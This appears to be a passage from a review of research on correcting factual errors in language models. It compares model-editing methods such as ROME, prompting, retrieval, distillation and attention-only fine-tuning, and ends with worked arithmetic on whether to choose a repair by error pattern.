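Many tests of editing replace a true answer with a false one. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether editing can correct real mistakes in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. They collected 19,249 questions from three public sets and edited each model on the questions it had answered wrongly. When Llama-2-7b-chat answered these questions normally after each edit, six editing methods corrected an average of 38.5%, compared with an average success rate of about 96% under the usual tests of editing. ROME corrected 58.5%, slightly less than the 61.1% for a simple form of fine-tuning.

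Much of the gap came from how earlier studies tested their edits. They used teacher forcing, which gives the model the previous tokens of the right answer before it predicts each token. They also ignored any output beyond the length of the expected answer.

Cutting off a model's output at the expected length hid many errors. In one comparison, Llama-3-8B edited with ROME was right 95.4% of the time with the cutoff, but only 47.8% when it could stop by itself. Often the edit had changed the answer, but the model repeated the new answer or added something irrelevant or false after it.

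After 1,000 edits made one at a time, the average success rate across methods and models was 9.3%. The simple form of fine-tuning reached 40.5%, but ROME scored about 0.1%. When Yang and colleagues edited models in small batches and kept testing the earlier edits, each new batch made the model lose more of the earlier edits. Interference between edits could explain this, but so could general damage to the model.

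Tests of side effects can also make an edit look more harmful than it was. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) reports scores for a Llama 3 8B model before any edit. On one half of a common test, the model scored 35.7% by one measure of accuracy and 97.6% by another. On the other half, it scored 0% and 81.2%. To tell whether an edit caused a low score, researchers therefore need to compare it with the same model's score before the edit.

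### Supplying a fact or helping the model recall it

The simplest way to provide a missing fact is to put it in the prompt. Cohen and colleagues began their prompts with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. On average, LLaMA's accuracy on the ripple tests was 29 percentage points higher than with ROME, and a larger model, GPT-NeoX, gained more than 10 points. The models could evidently work out many of the fact's consequences when the prompt contained it.

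Retrieval does something similar by searching for a relevant document and adding it to the prompt. This experiment is only indirect evidence that retrieval works, because the researchers supplied the correct fact themselves, while a search may return the wrong document. Retrieval also reveals little about why the model was wrong, since a document that contains the answer can correct an error whether the model never stored the fact, stored it wrongly or could not recall it.

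Thinking before answering mainly helps a model recall facts it has already encoded. Calderon and colleagues recommend larger models or better data coverage for encoding failures and changes after pretraining for recall failures, but they did not test these repairs against each other. They also used passages from the source article, rather than the wrong answers, to identify the failures.

### Answers that only seem lost

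A fine-tuned model may also seem to have forgotten a fact when it has only changed how it answers. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice medical questions. The model's exact-match score on general trivia, which requires the output to match an accepted answer, fell from 65.0% to 44.0%. But on a matched set of facts, its score on multiple-choice versions of the questions hardly changed.

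The researchers examined 300 trivia questions on which the model was scored correct before fine-tuning and incorrect afterwards. In 77.3% of cases, the problem was the format or length of the answer, which is understandable because the medical training examples gave an explanation along with the chosen option. The other cases included wrong answers, refusals and correct answers that the exact-match test had rejected.

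Adding four worked examples to the prompt recovered 270 of the 300 answers (90%). Only 232 of the 300 had problems of format or length, so the examples must have recovered at least 38 of the other 68. This suggests that some of the wrong answers were also temporary, though a few of those 38 may have been correct answers in an unlisted form.

The fall that Kaplan and colleagues found after fine-tuning is harder to explain this way, because it began only after their model had learned the question format. Exact-match scores could fall by a similar amount in both experiments, but worked examples seem a suitable repair only for the medical model.

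Chen and colleagues also tested a way to prevent the problem, recall-anchored distillation (RAD). During medical training, RAD shows the model unrelated Wikipedia-style passages and penalises the model when its next-token predictions differ from those it made before fine-tuning. RAD resembles the self-distillation that Kaplan and colleagues used, but applies the penalty to general text instead of the fine-tuning examples. Chen and colleagues compared RAD with replay, which trains the model to predict the same passages.

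| Model | Trivia score before fine-tuning | After ordinary fine-tuning | With replay | With RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.0% | 44.0% | 32.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.0% | 23.3% | 16.1% | 23.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 30.6% | 1.0% | 3.4% | 9.0% |

In Llama, RAD prevented a little over a third of the loss. It barely improved the larger Qwen model's trivia score, and the smaller Qwen model still scored far below its original level. Replay made the loss worse in two of the three models, so adding general text was not enough to prevent it. The exact-match score also doesn't distinguish better recall from shorter answers, so it is unclear how much each contributed to RAD's benefit.

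The 90% recovered with worked examples is not directly comparable with these figures, because it covers only a sample of answers the model had lost. But that recovery suggests trying a better prompt before changing the weights again.

### Protecting facts during fine-tuning

When new facts interfere with old ones, the best way to protect the old facts depends on whether the model needs to learn the new ones. If it doesn't, training only the attention weights is an alternative to self-distillation, because it largely prevents the model from learning the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues compared the two methods in their test with Alpaca.

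Attention-only training protected known facts slightly better than self-distillation did. Accuracy on those facts ended 0.9 percentage points below its peak, compared with 1.7 for self-distillation. But the model learned less from the instructions and became less helpful. In a test of response quality, a grader preferred its answers 47.2% of the time, compared with 52.3% for self-distillation and 50.5% for ordinary fine-tuning.

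This comparison comes closer than most to matching a repair to a fault, because other experiments by the same group had linked the forgetting to interference. But the group found that link by controlling the training data, not by inferring it from the model's wrong answers.

### Choosing a repair from the error pattern

None of these studies compares choosing repairs from error patterns alone with using one repair for every error. The method in *When Not to Trust Language Models* comes fairly close, since it uses retrieval only when the model is likely to need it, but it bases that choice on the subject's popularity rather than on the model's mistakes.

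A proper test of whether error patterns identify faults would sort errors by pattern, such as whether the model repeats one wrong answer or gives several different ones, and then try every repair on every group. If the patterns do identify faults, each repair should work best on a different group, and choosing the repair by pattern should correct more errors than using any single repair for all of them.

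Even perfectly separating recall failures from missing facts might not correct more errors than using retrieval for everything. Suppose that 60 of 100 errors are recall failures and 40 are missing facts, and that thinking corrects 50% of the recall failures and 10% of the missing facts. If retrieval corrects 70% of each, using it for everything corrects 70 errors, while using thinking for the recall failures and retrieval for the missing facts corrects 58.

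If retrieval corrects only 40% of both kinds of error, perhaps because good documents are hard to find, using it for every error corrects 40 errors, and thinking alone corrects 34. Choosing the right repair for each error corrects 46. But if the error patterns separated the two kinds no better than a coin toss, the expected total would be 37, fewer than using retrieval for every error.
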